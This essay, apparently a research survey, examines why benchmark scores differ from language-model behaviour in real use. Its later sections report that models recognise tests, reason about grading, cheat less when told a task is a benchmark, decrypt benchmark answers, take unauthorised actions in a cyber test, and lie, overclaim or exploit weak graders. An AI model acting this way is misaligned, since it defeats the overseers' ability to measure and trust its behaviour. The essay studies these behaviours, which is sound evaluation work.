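The left side is the average in use. The right side is an average over the test in which each item has the weight w(c) = P(c)/Q(c), the category's share of use divided by its share of the test. The weight is 1/6 for a coding item, 2.5 for an item about information and advice, and 2 for a writing or health item. In a test of 1,000 items, the 600 coding items count as 100 and the 200 on information and advice count as 500. The evaluator can reuse the model's existing answers and needs only a category for each item and an estimate of each category's share of use.

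The formula uses the same r(c) for the test and for real use, which assumes that the model passes equally often within each category in both. Statisticians call this assumption covariate shift. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) build it into their definition of a "deployment-weighted" score in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023) note in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* that nobody can verify it statistically without graded results from the new setting. To check it, an evaluator has to grade some real conversations.

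The assumption can fail because a category contains a different mix of questions in the test and in real use. Suppose that model A passes 80% of factual health questions and 40% of questions about symptoms, and the test has equal numbers of each, which gives the 60% in the table. If three quarters of real health questions are about symptoms, the pass rate in use is 50%, and the overall score is 80% instead of 81%. Finer categories make the assumption more plausible, but the estimates become noisier because each category has fewer items. Splitting health into these two categories would correct the error here but leave only 25 items in each on a 1,000-item test.

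The wording of questions also affects scores. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased benchmark questions and concluded that benchmarks overstate absolute performance, though they may still be reasonable for comparing models. Reweighting doesn't correct this error, because a question and its paraphrase belong to the same category and get the same weight.

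### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make a score less precise, because the result depends heavily on a minority of the items. The usual measure is the effective sample size, where n is the number of items:

n_eff = (Σ w)² / Σ w² = n / Σ [P(c)² / Q(c)]

In the example, the sum in the last expression is 0.017 + 0.6 + 1.25 + 0.2 ≈ 2.07, so the 1,000 items carry about as much information as 484 drawn at random from real use. The 95% margin of error on the 81% score is about 3.5 points either way, compared with 2.4 for 1,000 items in the same proportions as real use.

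The formula also shows which new items would help most. Adding 300 more coding questions would raise the effective sample size from 484 to 485. Adding 300 questions about information and advice instead would raise it to about 760.

*PowerBench* (2026), a study of bias in how models handle requests that would shift power, had the same problem when it weighted models by their traffic. One model, GPT-5.6-luna, received so much traffic that the 24 models in the analysis were equivalent to only 5.3 equally weighted ones. Without it, the other 23 were equivalent to 12.4. The study reran every usage-weighted analysis without that model but kept it in the main results because real traffic was that uneven during the period.

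Zhang and colleagues offer a way to recover some precision when grading every item carefully would take too much work. An expert or answer key grades a random subset of the items, while a rough score, such as one from another model, is available for all of them. For each category, the method takes the average grade in the subset and adjusts it according to how far the average rough score in the subset differs from the average over all the items. If the rough scores are too high by the same amount for every answer, the error cancels out. Across eight benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues report efficiency gains of 2.73 to 11.03 times for pass rates by category. They also derive a version for usage-weighted scores but don't test it in their experiments.

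### When a category is missing

If the test has no health items, their weight is undefined, because it would be 10% divided by zero. The other three categories contribute 9.5 + 25.5 + 40 = 75 points to model A's score in use. Health contributes between 0 and 10 points, depending on a pass rate that nobody has measured, so the score could be from 75% to 85%.

Dropping health and rescaling the other categories to 100% gives 75/0.9 = 83.3%, which is 2.3 points too high in the example. Rescaling is accurate only if the model does as well on health as on everything else, and here it passes only 60% of health questions.

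The band is as wide as the missing categories' share of use. For the Warsaw chatbot, whose generated questions omitted the academic calendar, it would be 7.5 points wide. Adding items in the other categories would not narrow the band, but adding a few in the missing category would. With 50 health questions, the health pass rate would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, which would add only about 1.4 points of uncertainty to the overall score.

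An uncertainty range that is acceptable for a pass rate may be too wide to be useful for the rate of a rare failure. If a model fails on 0.1% of the requests a test covers, and the test leaves out 1% of real use, the model's failure rate in use could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 1.1%.

### Bounds that need only the distance

An evaluator who knows the distance but has no results by category can still limit how far the average can move. Let h(c) be the average loss in category c, where each reply has a loss between 0 for a pass and 1 for a failure. Then:

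|Σ P(c) h(c) − Σ Q(c) h(c)| ≤ TV(P, Q)

The worst case in the example is a model that never fails at coding and always fails at everything else. Its failure rate is 40% on the test and 90% in use, a difference of exactly 0.50. Model A fails on 11.25% of the test, so the upper bound on its failure rate in real use is 61.25%, compared with an actual rate of 19%.

If A's failure rates are known to lie between 5% and 40% in every category, the bound shrinks to 0.50 × 35 = 17.5 points. But an evaluator who has the rate for each category can reweight those rates instead of using the bound. The bound also assumes that failure rates within a category are the same in both settings. Without that assumption, the evaluator would have to measure the distance between the settings over exact inputs instead of categories. Hardly any real prompt appears word for word in a test, so that distance would be close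 to 1, and the bound would allow almost any failure rate.

*A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) considers a classifier that is trained on one kind of data and then labels another. Its first upper bound on the classifier's error on the new data is the error on the original data, plus twice the total variation distance between the two data distributions, plus a term for any change in the correct labels. The factor of two isn't needed when losses lie between 0 and 1, and *Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version without it.

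Ben-David and colleagues see two drawbacks in total variation distance. Samples can't give an accurate estimate of it for arbitrary distributions, and it counts differences that could never affect the classifier's errors. Their second bound replaces it with a distance that depends on what a given family of classifiers can detect. A simple version of the idea is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. If the best one in the family can only guess, the two sets are alike in every respect that the family can pick up. The bound is:

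new error ≤ old error + ½ D + 4 √[(2d log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m] + λ

Here D is the estimated distance, m is the number of unlabelled examples from each setting, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The VC dimension, d, measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any single classifier in the family can achieve on the two settings.

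The bound adds a distance that an evaluator can estimate without grading any real use. But the other terms are far too large for a language model. The VC dimension of common kinds of neural network grows at least as fast as the number of parameters, and large language models have billions. If the VC dimension d were one billion, the square-root term alone would exceed 1, or 100% error, until each sample held about 900 billion messages. Nobody can calculate λ without graded results from real use, which the bound was meant to make unnecessary. The bound is loose partly because it covers every classifier in the family at once, while an evaluator has a single finished model to assess.

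Breitholtz and Johansson computed four such bounds for neural networks on two image tasks, handwritten digits and chest X-rays, which they had designed to satisfy the assumptions. All four bounds were above 100% error. Some became informative when they used part of the training data to choose the starting point of the analysis, and the tightest one that needed no labels from the new setting was based on reweighting. That bound assumed that the weights used for reweighting were known perfectly, and it applied to a random mixture of similar networks rather than to a single network.

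### How much scores have moved

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) rescored 8 to 14 models on each of four benchmarks, using 100,000 random sets of weights for the items. A model's score could change by up to 10% on three of the benchmarks and up to 3% on the fourth, which tests news summaries. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half of the draws. Other weights, based on which items the models tended to pass or fail together, moved some models by as many as five places in the ranking.

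The study used no data on real use, so it shows how sensitive scores are to arbitrary weights. The effects of random weights on single items also tend to cancel out. On ANLI's 1,200 test items, the score of a model with 60% accuracy would typically move by about 1.4 points, so the 10% figure is an extreme among a very large number of draws. Real use changes the weight of whole categories at once, which can move a score more than a typical random draw does.

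Ailem and colleagues also looked for similarities among items that models passed or failed together. On ANLI, these items shared the reasons people had given for a model's mistakes, such as an inability to add up numbers, rather than similar prompt text. If a model's pass rate depends on whether a question needs arithmetic, reweighting by topic may therefore leave most of the error in place.

Some rankings stay the same under any plausible weights. *Task- and Session-Level Model Routing* (2026) compared four routers, which are programs that choose a model for each request, on four benchmarks. It then reweighted their success rates for five mixes of traffic, and the same router came first every time. Reweighting can reverse the order of two models only if each does better than the other in some category. Buyers could check whether a ranking changes under their own weights with a tool like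 the prototype leaderboard that *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) mentions, where users weight groups of prompts and recompute the ranking.

Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, built 192 pairs of training and evaluation sets from the opening messages of real English conversations in WildChat, dated April 2023 to May 2024. The two sets in each pair came from different periods, groups of users or places. The researchers trained 81 models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on the mismatched prompts and compared each with a model trained on prompts that matched the evaluation set. GPT-4o judged which reply was better. They measured how similar the sets of prompts were with MAUVE, which has a maximum of 1 and gave 0.96 for random samples of the same prompts.

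| What differed | Similarity of prompts | Comparisons lost | Comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | 0.54 | 44% | 37% |
| User group | 0.61 | 87% | 2% |
| Place | 0.05 | 88% | 1% |

Over all 192 settings, the mismatched models lost 73% of comparisons. Seegmiller and Preum describe this as a large drop in performance, but a model can lose most comparisons by a small margin, so the figure does not mean that its pass rate fell by 73%, or by any particular amount.

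The similarity scores don't predict the losses well. Prompts from different user groups were more alike than prompts from different periods, yet models mismatched by user group lost about twice as often as models mismatched by period. The design explains some of this difference. In the comparisons over time, the rival's training data came from every month up to the one in the evaluation, so it overlapped with the mismatched model's. The gaps between user groups may also be inflated. The researchers removed exact duplicates, but they noticed that heavy users repeatedly sent the same template with small changes. A rival trained on near-copies of the evaluation prompts would have an advantage that is weak evidence about users in general.

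In some cases, models lost less often when their training and evaluation prompts were more alike. A model trained on prompts from Tokyo and evaluated on prompts from California, which were unusually similar, lost 77% of its comparisons, compared with an average of 88% across pairs of different places. But the study compares training prompts with evaluation prompts, so it can't show how much a benchmark score differs from the score in real use.

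### Whether reweighted scores predict better

In *Importance Sampling is All You Need*, Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used reweighting to predict scores on one set of programming problems from results on another. They trained a separate model on each set to estimate how likely a prompt was to appear in that set, then weighted each prompt by the ratio of the two estimates rather than sorting the problems into categories. They capped extreme weights so that a few prompts could not dominate the estimate, and they recommend treating widely varying weights as a warning that the sets overlap too little.

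For four CodeLlama models, the predicted scores differed from the real ones by 1.1 points out of 100 on average. These scores measure how closely a program resembles a reference solution. The error was about 2.2 points for the share of problems solved at the first attempt, which the team tested on only one model.

These errors are small partly because there was little to correct. When the two sets swapped roles, three of the simpler methods made errors of equal size and opposite sign, as they would if they had used the first set's plain average to predict the second's. Those three methods had an average error of 1.7 points, so reweighting apparently improved on the raw score by only about 0.6 points.

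*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) reports a clearer success in medicine. Its method estimates how well a predictive model will do on a new group of patients when doctors have tested only some of the patients in the old group. Its estimates were closer to the true error than those from standard procedures. The experiments used partly simulated intensive-care records, and the method can fail if some of the new patients are unlike anyone in the old group.

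Neither experiment compares a language model's test scores with its results in real use. A developer could make this comparison by recording the raw and reweighted scores before release, then grading a random sample of replies from real use. For model A, 200 graded replies would give a margin of error of about 5.4 points. If the true pass rate were 81%, that would usually be enough to rule out the raw score of 88.75%. The estimate would not depend on any assumption about pass rates within categories.

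## Differences that remain when the questions are the same

Reweighting adjusts a test score to match the mix of questions in real use, but it assumes that a model does as well on a given question in real use as in the test. That can be false even when the wording is identical. In real use, the model may have facts about the user from their account, a person has to describe the problem and act on the answer, and the conversation usually lacks the cues that let a model recognise a test.

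### The same question from 800 accounts

Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, recruited 800 participants in the United States, half of them ChatGPT users and half Gemini users. Each participant logged in to the chatbot, entered 13 prompts and pasted the answers into a survey. Nine prompts asked for recommendations, such as films or credit cards. Two were multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of general knowledge, and two came from ETHICS, a benchmark of simple moral judgements. The researchers also sent the prompts repeatedly to the same models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, through the API with no user history.

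When the prompt asked for companies the user might like, Tesla appeared in 93% of runs without history and Patagonia in 91%, compared with 35% and 37% in people's own accounts. Answers from the accounts were more varied on all nine recommendation questions. This variety can be appropriate, since people in different cities should get different restaurants. It is more worrying on questions with one right answer, and on one MMLU question the answers from the accounts included all four options. But the researchers chose the four benchmark questions because their answers already varied without history, so they can't show how often an account changes a benchmark answer.

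A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently even with no user history. The repeated API runs measured this variation at a temperature of 1, a setting at which the model picks each word fragment with the probability it has calculated for it. The answers from the accounts varied more than those from the API runs.

The design can't fully separate chance from history, however, because each participant asked each question only once. Suppose half the answers to a question are right. Half the accounts might always get it right while the others never do, or every account might get it right half the time. Asking twice in each account would distinguish these cases. If p is the overall pass rate and b is the share of accounts that answer correctly both times, the variance between accounts is b − p². It is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 in the first case and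 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 in the second.

The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of a user's history from the effect of the product. A chatbot app has its own system prompt and may use different settings from the API, so even a new account could get different answers. According to the appendix of Wang's preprint, the survey asked ChatGPT users to switch memory on and invited them to fill in custom instructions, which may have made their answers more personal than usual. Only 800 of the 1,606 people who started the survey finished it. Of the 32 usable links to original chats that were checked, 27 contained a proper answer to the right question, and four contained earlier conversation that should not have been there.

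Wang and colleagues simulated ten users on 514 MMLU questions because paying people to answer a whole benchmark this way would have cost too much. They put either an unrelated WildChat conversation or an invented personal profile before each question. Scores varied more between these simulated users than between ten repeated runs without history. The added text also lowered Gemini's average, with every simulated user's score below every score without history.

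The researchers conclude that personalisation could completely reorder a leaderboard on which the top two models are 0.6 points apart and the first and fifth are 3.7 points apart. This would happen only if personalisation affected some models more than others, since the order would stay the same if it lowered every model's score by two points. A random conversation from a stranger may also distract a model in a way that a product's memory, which selects what to include, does not.

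On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini gave at least one answer after a past conversation that had not appeared in ten runs without history. This figure also needs to be reduced, because some of these answers would have appeared by chance. An answer with a 5% probability on each run has a 60% chance of being absent from ten runs and a 40% chance of appearing in the next ten, so it has a 24% chance of looking new in the second batch. The paper includes no comparison between two batches without history, which would show how much of the 23% to subtract.

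A developer could separate these effects by having volunteers with established accounts ask the app each test question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. The difference between the answers with memory on and off would measure the effect of memory, and variation between repeated answers under the same setting would measure chance.

For questions without an answer key, people should judge the replies, preferably the users themselves. Most research on personalisation has used invented users and model judges, but *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) collected 550 real conversations and thousands of human judgements. The Language Interaction Lab's summary of the work (2026) reports that model judges rate personalised answers highly while people are less impressed. One of its examples is a chatbot that suggests a computer-themed holiday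 because the user once mentioned being a software developer. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) tested four model judges on personalised research reports and found that none predicted users' satisfaction better than always guessing the more common answer.

### People using a model for medical decisions

Users can also end up with the wrong answer when the model can produce the right one. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Nature Medicine*) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read descriptions of everyday medical situations, with causes ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and imagined being the patient. They chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that had influenced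 their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each of the ten scenarios, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted. Each group supplied 600 responses. Separately, the researchers gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same two questions.

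Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using those models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the people using models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies a rate of up to about 48%.

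Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of the conversations, compared with 94.9% when the models saw the whole scenario, a drop of about 26 percentage points. The rate fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

People often left out details that the model needed. In 16 of 30 closely read transcripts, the first message was incomplete, and in seven of those the user added symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a brain bleed in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were right, so people were barely better at picking out the correct suggestions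 than someone choosing at random.

The gap for naming conditions may be partly due to the scoring. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. A model that listed more conditions would have had more chances to match. The choice among five levels of care doesn't have this problem, and the gap there is smaller, at about 12 points or more.

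Nobody in the study was ill, and a frightened patient might describe symptoms more or less carefully than the participants did. Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024, so the exact rates don't apply to current models. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but a higher score on scenarios that already include every detail would not show this.

Exam scores did little to predict these failures. The researchers tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a scenario while fewer than 20% of the people using it got that scenario right. Across models and scenarios, the two sets of scores were largely uncorrelated. Reweighting MedQA to match the medical questions people ask would not help, because each MedQA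 question already includes the relevant details and the model, rather than a user, gives the final answer.

A developer can measure the loss with a similar experiment, giving some people the model and others their usual resources, then scoring their decisions. With 600 responses in each group, the margin of error on the difference between them is about 5.6 points, or slightly more because many people answered twice. Bean and colleagues paid each participant £2.25, about £2,900 in total. Doctors' time and the software would add to that, but the cost of participants is too low to be a good reason for a large company to skip such a trial.

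### Simulated users as substitutes

Replacing the participants with language models would be even cheaper. Bean and colleagues tried this in 300 conversations, with one model playing the patient and consulting another. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time. Both rates were well above those of the real participants.

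Simulated patients mostly did not struggle with the same scenarios as real ones, so a developer could not easily correct for the overestimate. When the simulated patients' score for the level of care was 10 points higher on one scenario than another, the real participants' score was only about 2 to 3 points higher on average. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated. The simulated patients were also much too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did.

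*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) looks for similar differences in coding and writing. The researchers took 5,000 WildChat conversations for each task, summarised what each user wanted, and had 24 simulators pursue the same goals in conversation with an assistant. Another model described each user's behaviour, including how they made requests, gave background and reacted to replies. The researchers sorted these descriptions into 500 clusters and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the real and simulated users' distributions across the clusters.

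As a baseline, they compared the real users with other real WildChat users who had similar goals.

| Users compared with the real ones | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, the furthest from real users | 0.608 | 0.660 |

By a rough calculation, chance alone would make two random samples of this size differ by about 0.025, so the two groups of real users were practically indistinguishable. Every simulator was much further from real users. UserLM-8b came closest on writing, but it had an unfair advantage because its training data included WildChat. Larger models were not reliably better, and a Llama model with 8 billion parameters was closer to real users than one with 70 billion on both tasks.

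The simulators came fairly close to real users in what they asked for and the background they gave. They differed more in tone and in the kinds of conversational move they made, such as informing, requesting or agreeing. But when the researchers compared the raw text of the conversations instead of the descriptions, all the simulators looked close to real users, because people and simulators pursuing the same goal use much the same words.

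The clusters seem meaningful. Fifteen people each looked at sets of three descriptions, two from one cluster and one from another, and picked the odd one out 86.7% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Part of the measured gap may come from the different assistants. The real users talked to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a much newer Qwen model. Someone whose assistant keeps making mistakes will write more corrections. The baseline doesn't remove this effect, because both groups of real users had the older assistants.

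The divergence also doesn't show how much an assistant's score would change, since users can behave differently and still get the same result. To find out, a developer could give a sample of the tasks to real people and simulators and compare the scores task by task. Simulated users would be a reasonable substitute on the kinds of task where the scores agree. Mehri and colleagues also found that a mix of simulators with different habits was closer to real users than either simulator alone, so using several is an easy improvement.

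### Three measures of test recognition

A model may also respond to signs that it is in a test. Williams and colleagues measured this in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

- **Detection.** A separate run of GPT-5.2 sorted the finished records into tests and real use.
- **Stated awareness.** A monitor searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for explicit statements that it was being evaluated for alignment, which here means whether it behaves as its developers intend.
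- **Metagaming.** Another monitor searched the chain of thought for reasoning about oversight, such as how someone would grade the work. OpenAI borrows the term from tabletop games, in which a player metagames by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move.

The table gives the share of records that met each description. In the replayed conversations, GPT-5.2 wrote new replies to real users' messages. Scheming means pursuing a hidden aim, and reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task.

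| Records | Detected as tests | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (programming) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
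| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions and answers) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

The detector did about equally well on public and private tests, and on tests of ability and alignment. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model's abilities or wanted help with school assignments. A model that behaved better whenever it thought it was being tested would therefore also behave better in about one real conversation in 19.

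Detection measures what a model can do when somebody shows it the finished record and asks it directly. It doesn't show that the model was thinking about that question while it worked. On AIME, the detector recognised 99.93% of the records, but the model wrote about oversight in only 1.46% of them. The other two measures come closer to what the model was considering at the time, but they miss any recognition that it didn't write down.

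Recent models seem to recognise some tests without mentioning it in their written output. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had significant rates of test recognition and reasoning about grading, which did not always appear in what it wrote. In the same month, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote that it was being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Sonnet 5's internal activity also appeared to distinguish tests from real use in most cases, though the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

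Anthropic now also checks the model's internal activity for signs that it recognises a test. An investigator with tools for reading this activity reviews records of automated behaviour tests, and a judge scores each record from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the readings link recognition of the test to a particular choice the model made. According to cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports that 43% of its records scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

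These percentages cannot be compared with those for GPT-5.2, because they come from different tests and use a different definition. As cheema objects, Anthropic also reports neither the direction nor the size of the effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour, and these matter most for interpreting a score. A choice influenced by recognition could make the model look safer or less safe than it is in use, or could hardly affect the result.

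Recognizing a test can also raise a model's ability score. BrowseComp tests how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that in some cases the model worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers. A correct answer obtained this way doesn't show how well the model would find information for a user.

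### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Comparing runs in which a model mentions a test with runs in which it doesn't can be misleading. When Apollo Research tested GPT-5 for deception before its release, the model stated that someone was testing its alignment in 14.4% of all runs but in only 7.2% of the runs in which it acted deceptively, so it appeared to behave better when it mentioned the test. In its system card, OpenAI took this as a sign that GPT-5 behaved well because it recognised the test.

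Apollo withdrew that interpretation after finding, on closer analysis, that the link came from differences between the test scenarios, as *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* explains. For example, suppose a model states its awareness in 40% of runs and deceives in 1% in one scenario, but states its awareness in 5% and deceives in 10% in another. Suppose also that, within each scenario, it deceives at the same rate whether or not it has stated its awareness. Pooling equal numbers of runs from the two scenarios would still give a deception rate of 2.0% with stated awareness and 6.5% without it.

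Within most of Apollo's scenarios, stated awareness of being tested was not significantly related to deception. In one, GPT-5 was more likely to deceive when it had mentioned the test, apparently because it reasoned at greater length about the ethical conflict in those runs. In a scenario with an impossible coding task, a stricter definition of deception reduced the rate of deception from 57% to 2.1%, which also weakened the overall link between awareness and deception.

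This analysis corrects a mistaken inference, but it can't rule out that the model behaves differently when it recognises a test without saying so. GPT-5 deceived in 2.46% of runs overall. If it had silently recognised 95% of the runs as tests, and all of its deception had occurred in the other 5%, it would have deceived in about 49% of those runs. The low overall rate doesn't exclude this possibility, though there is no evidence that it happened.

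In a cybersecurity test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested, as XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports. The newer models differ from Mythos 5 in both respects, so comparing their rates of misconduct can't separate the two explanations.

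Stronger evidence comes from changing the cue while keeping the model and the task the same. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that did this. The task offered the model a tempting way to cheat, and in some runs the researcher added a line at the start stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% without it and 53% with it. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), so this result gives a first indication of the direction that cheema found missing from the system card.

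The experiment shows that a plain statement changed Fable 5.2's behaviour in one task. It doesn't measure what happens when the model becomes suspicious without being told anything, and the model may have taken the statement as a hint to behave well. peralice did the work in a couple of days, using the wording that had seemed most revealing in earlier experiments, and calls the results very tentative. Fable 5.2 may also have recognised some of the runs without the statement as tests, in which case 34% understates how often it would cheat if it suspected nothing.

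Other results in the same post suggest that low cheating rates in such traps don't carry over to ordinary work. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs across peralice's set of traps, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5. But it did cheat on a normal programming task with an exploitable flaw, and peralice's impression is that it lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

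Developers sometimes discard a test because the model recognises it as one. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of extreme scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model so often said it was being tested, according to the system card, as quoted by Willison (2025). Withholding the results avoids a misleading number but leaves the behaviour unmeasured.

A more informative check is to run the same model on two versions of each test, one with obvious cues that it is a test and one that looks like real use. Comparing the failure rates within each scenario avoids the error in the first analysis of GPT-5. A drop as large as Fable 5.2's, from 34% to 7%, would usually show up with about 30 runs of each version. Distinguishing a failure rate of 5% from one of 2.5% would take about 900 runs of each.

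The evaluator also has to run the detector on both versions. If the detector classes the realistic version as a test 99% of the time, the model has probably recognized it as one, and equal failure rates are not evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test. The target is the 5.38% rate at which the detector classes real conversations as tests, although another model would need its own baseline.

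## Replaying real conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

The most direct way to make a test resemble real use is to build it from real conversations. OpenAI's method, deployment simulation, takes conversations that people had with an older model, cuts each one off after a user's message and has an unreleased model write the next reply. The conversations are a random sample, so they don't need reweighting. GPT-5.2 mistook replayed conversations for tests no more often than it did real ones.

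Williams and colleagues published the full account in June 2026 and revised it in July. Three of them had described an earlier study on OpenAI's alignment blog in December 2025, and the newer one uses refined versions of its categories of misbehaviour.

### The five steps

Let Y be the model in use now and X the candidate to replace it.

1. The team draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with Y. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message and discards the rest. What remains is the conversation prefix.
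2. X writes the next reply to each prefix, in conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any important finds to its list, fixes a grader prompt for each behaviour and counts how often each one occurs.
5. If the company releases X, the team runs the same graders on real conversations with X and compares the rates.

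The forecast for a behaviour c is r_c(X → Y), the share of X's replies to Y's prefixes that the grader flags. It estimates r_c(X), the share of X's replies that the same grader will flag in real use. In effect, the method uses the old model's usage distribution P and measures the failure rate h on the new model.

The audit is the hardest step to check because it has to find problems that nobody has defined. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search for such problems in real conversations. Model judges identify conversations in which the user's mood gets worse and assess whether ChatGPT caused it. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's published rules for its models. More capable judges were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. But a replay stops at the model's reply, so an audit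 before release has to judge the reply without a user reaction.

### Four releases and twenty behaviours

The study covers the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason before they answer. It uses about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 200,000 with each of the first three models and 700,000 with GPT-5.4. Each model after GPT-5 replied to prefixes from its predecessor's conversations, which gave three sets of forecasts for 20 behaviours, or 60 forecasts.

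Eleven of the behaviours are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a search. GPT-5 Thinking graded the last reply in each conversation. When grading for misalignment, it could also read the model's chain of thought.

The team left out business accounts, API use, conversations with files, Temporary Chats, conversations by OpenAI employees, and traffic from Codex, the company's coding agent.

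The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact, so only GPT-5.4 provides a blind test. The team registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release, it made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates, which came from the second and third weeks after release, until 21 April. The April forecasts were therefore blind, but they came too late to inform OpenAI's decision to release the model.

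### One forecast worked through

When GPT-5.4 replied to GPT-5.2's prefixes, the grader flagged 25.1 replies per 100,000 as hateful. After release, the real rate was 39.0. Williams and colleagues divide the larger number by the smaller:

error = max(39.0 / 25.1, 25.1 / 39.0) ≈ 1.55

A forecast too high by the same factor, about 60.6, would have the same error. They prefer a factor to a difference because the real rates run from about 2 to more than 300 per 100,000. A miss of 14 per 100,000 would be small for the most common behaviour but very large for the rarest. To avoid dividing by zero, they estimate every rate as (K + ½)/(N + 1), where K is the number of flagged replies out of N. If none of 200,000 replies is flagged, the estimated rate is about 0.25 per 100,000.

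The team compared its forecasts with two rivals. One assumes that nothing changes, so it takes GPT-5.2's real rate for hate, 17.9, and is wrong by a factor of 2.2. The other starts from Challenging Prompts, a stress test that OpenAI built from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For each behaviour, the team fitted a line to the three earlier models:

log q = α log x + β

Here x is the failure rate on the stress test and q is the rate in real use. For hate, the line gives 18.6, which is off by a factor of 2.1, so the replay gave the closest estimate.

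The stress-test forecast is a fairly weak baseline, because the team had only three points to estimate the line's two unknowns. GPT-5.4 failed none of the stress-test prompts about non-violent crime, which gave a forecast of 0.7 per 100,000, while the real rate was 11.4.

### Mixed results

Other behaviours gave very different results. The rates in this table are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Error of replay | Error of assuming no change |
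|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 | 3.2 |
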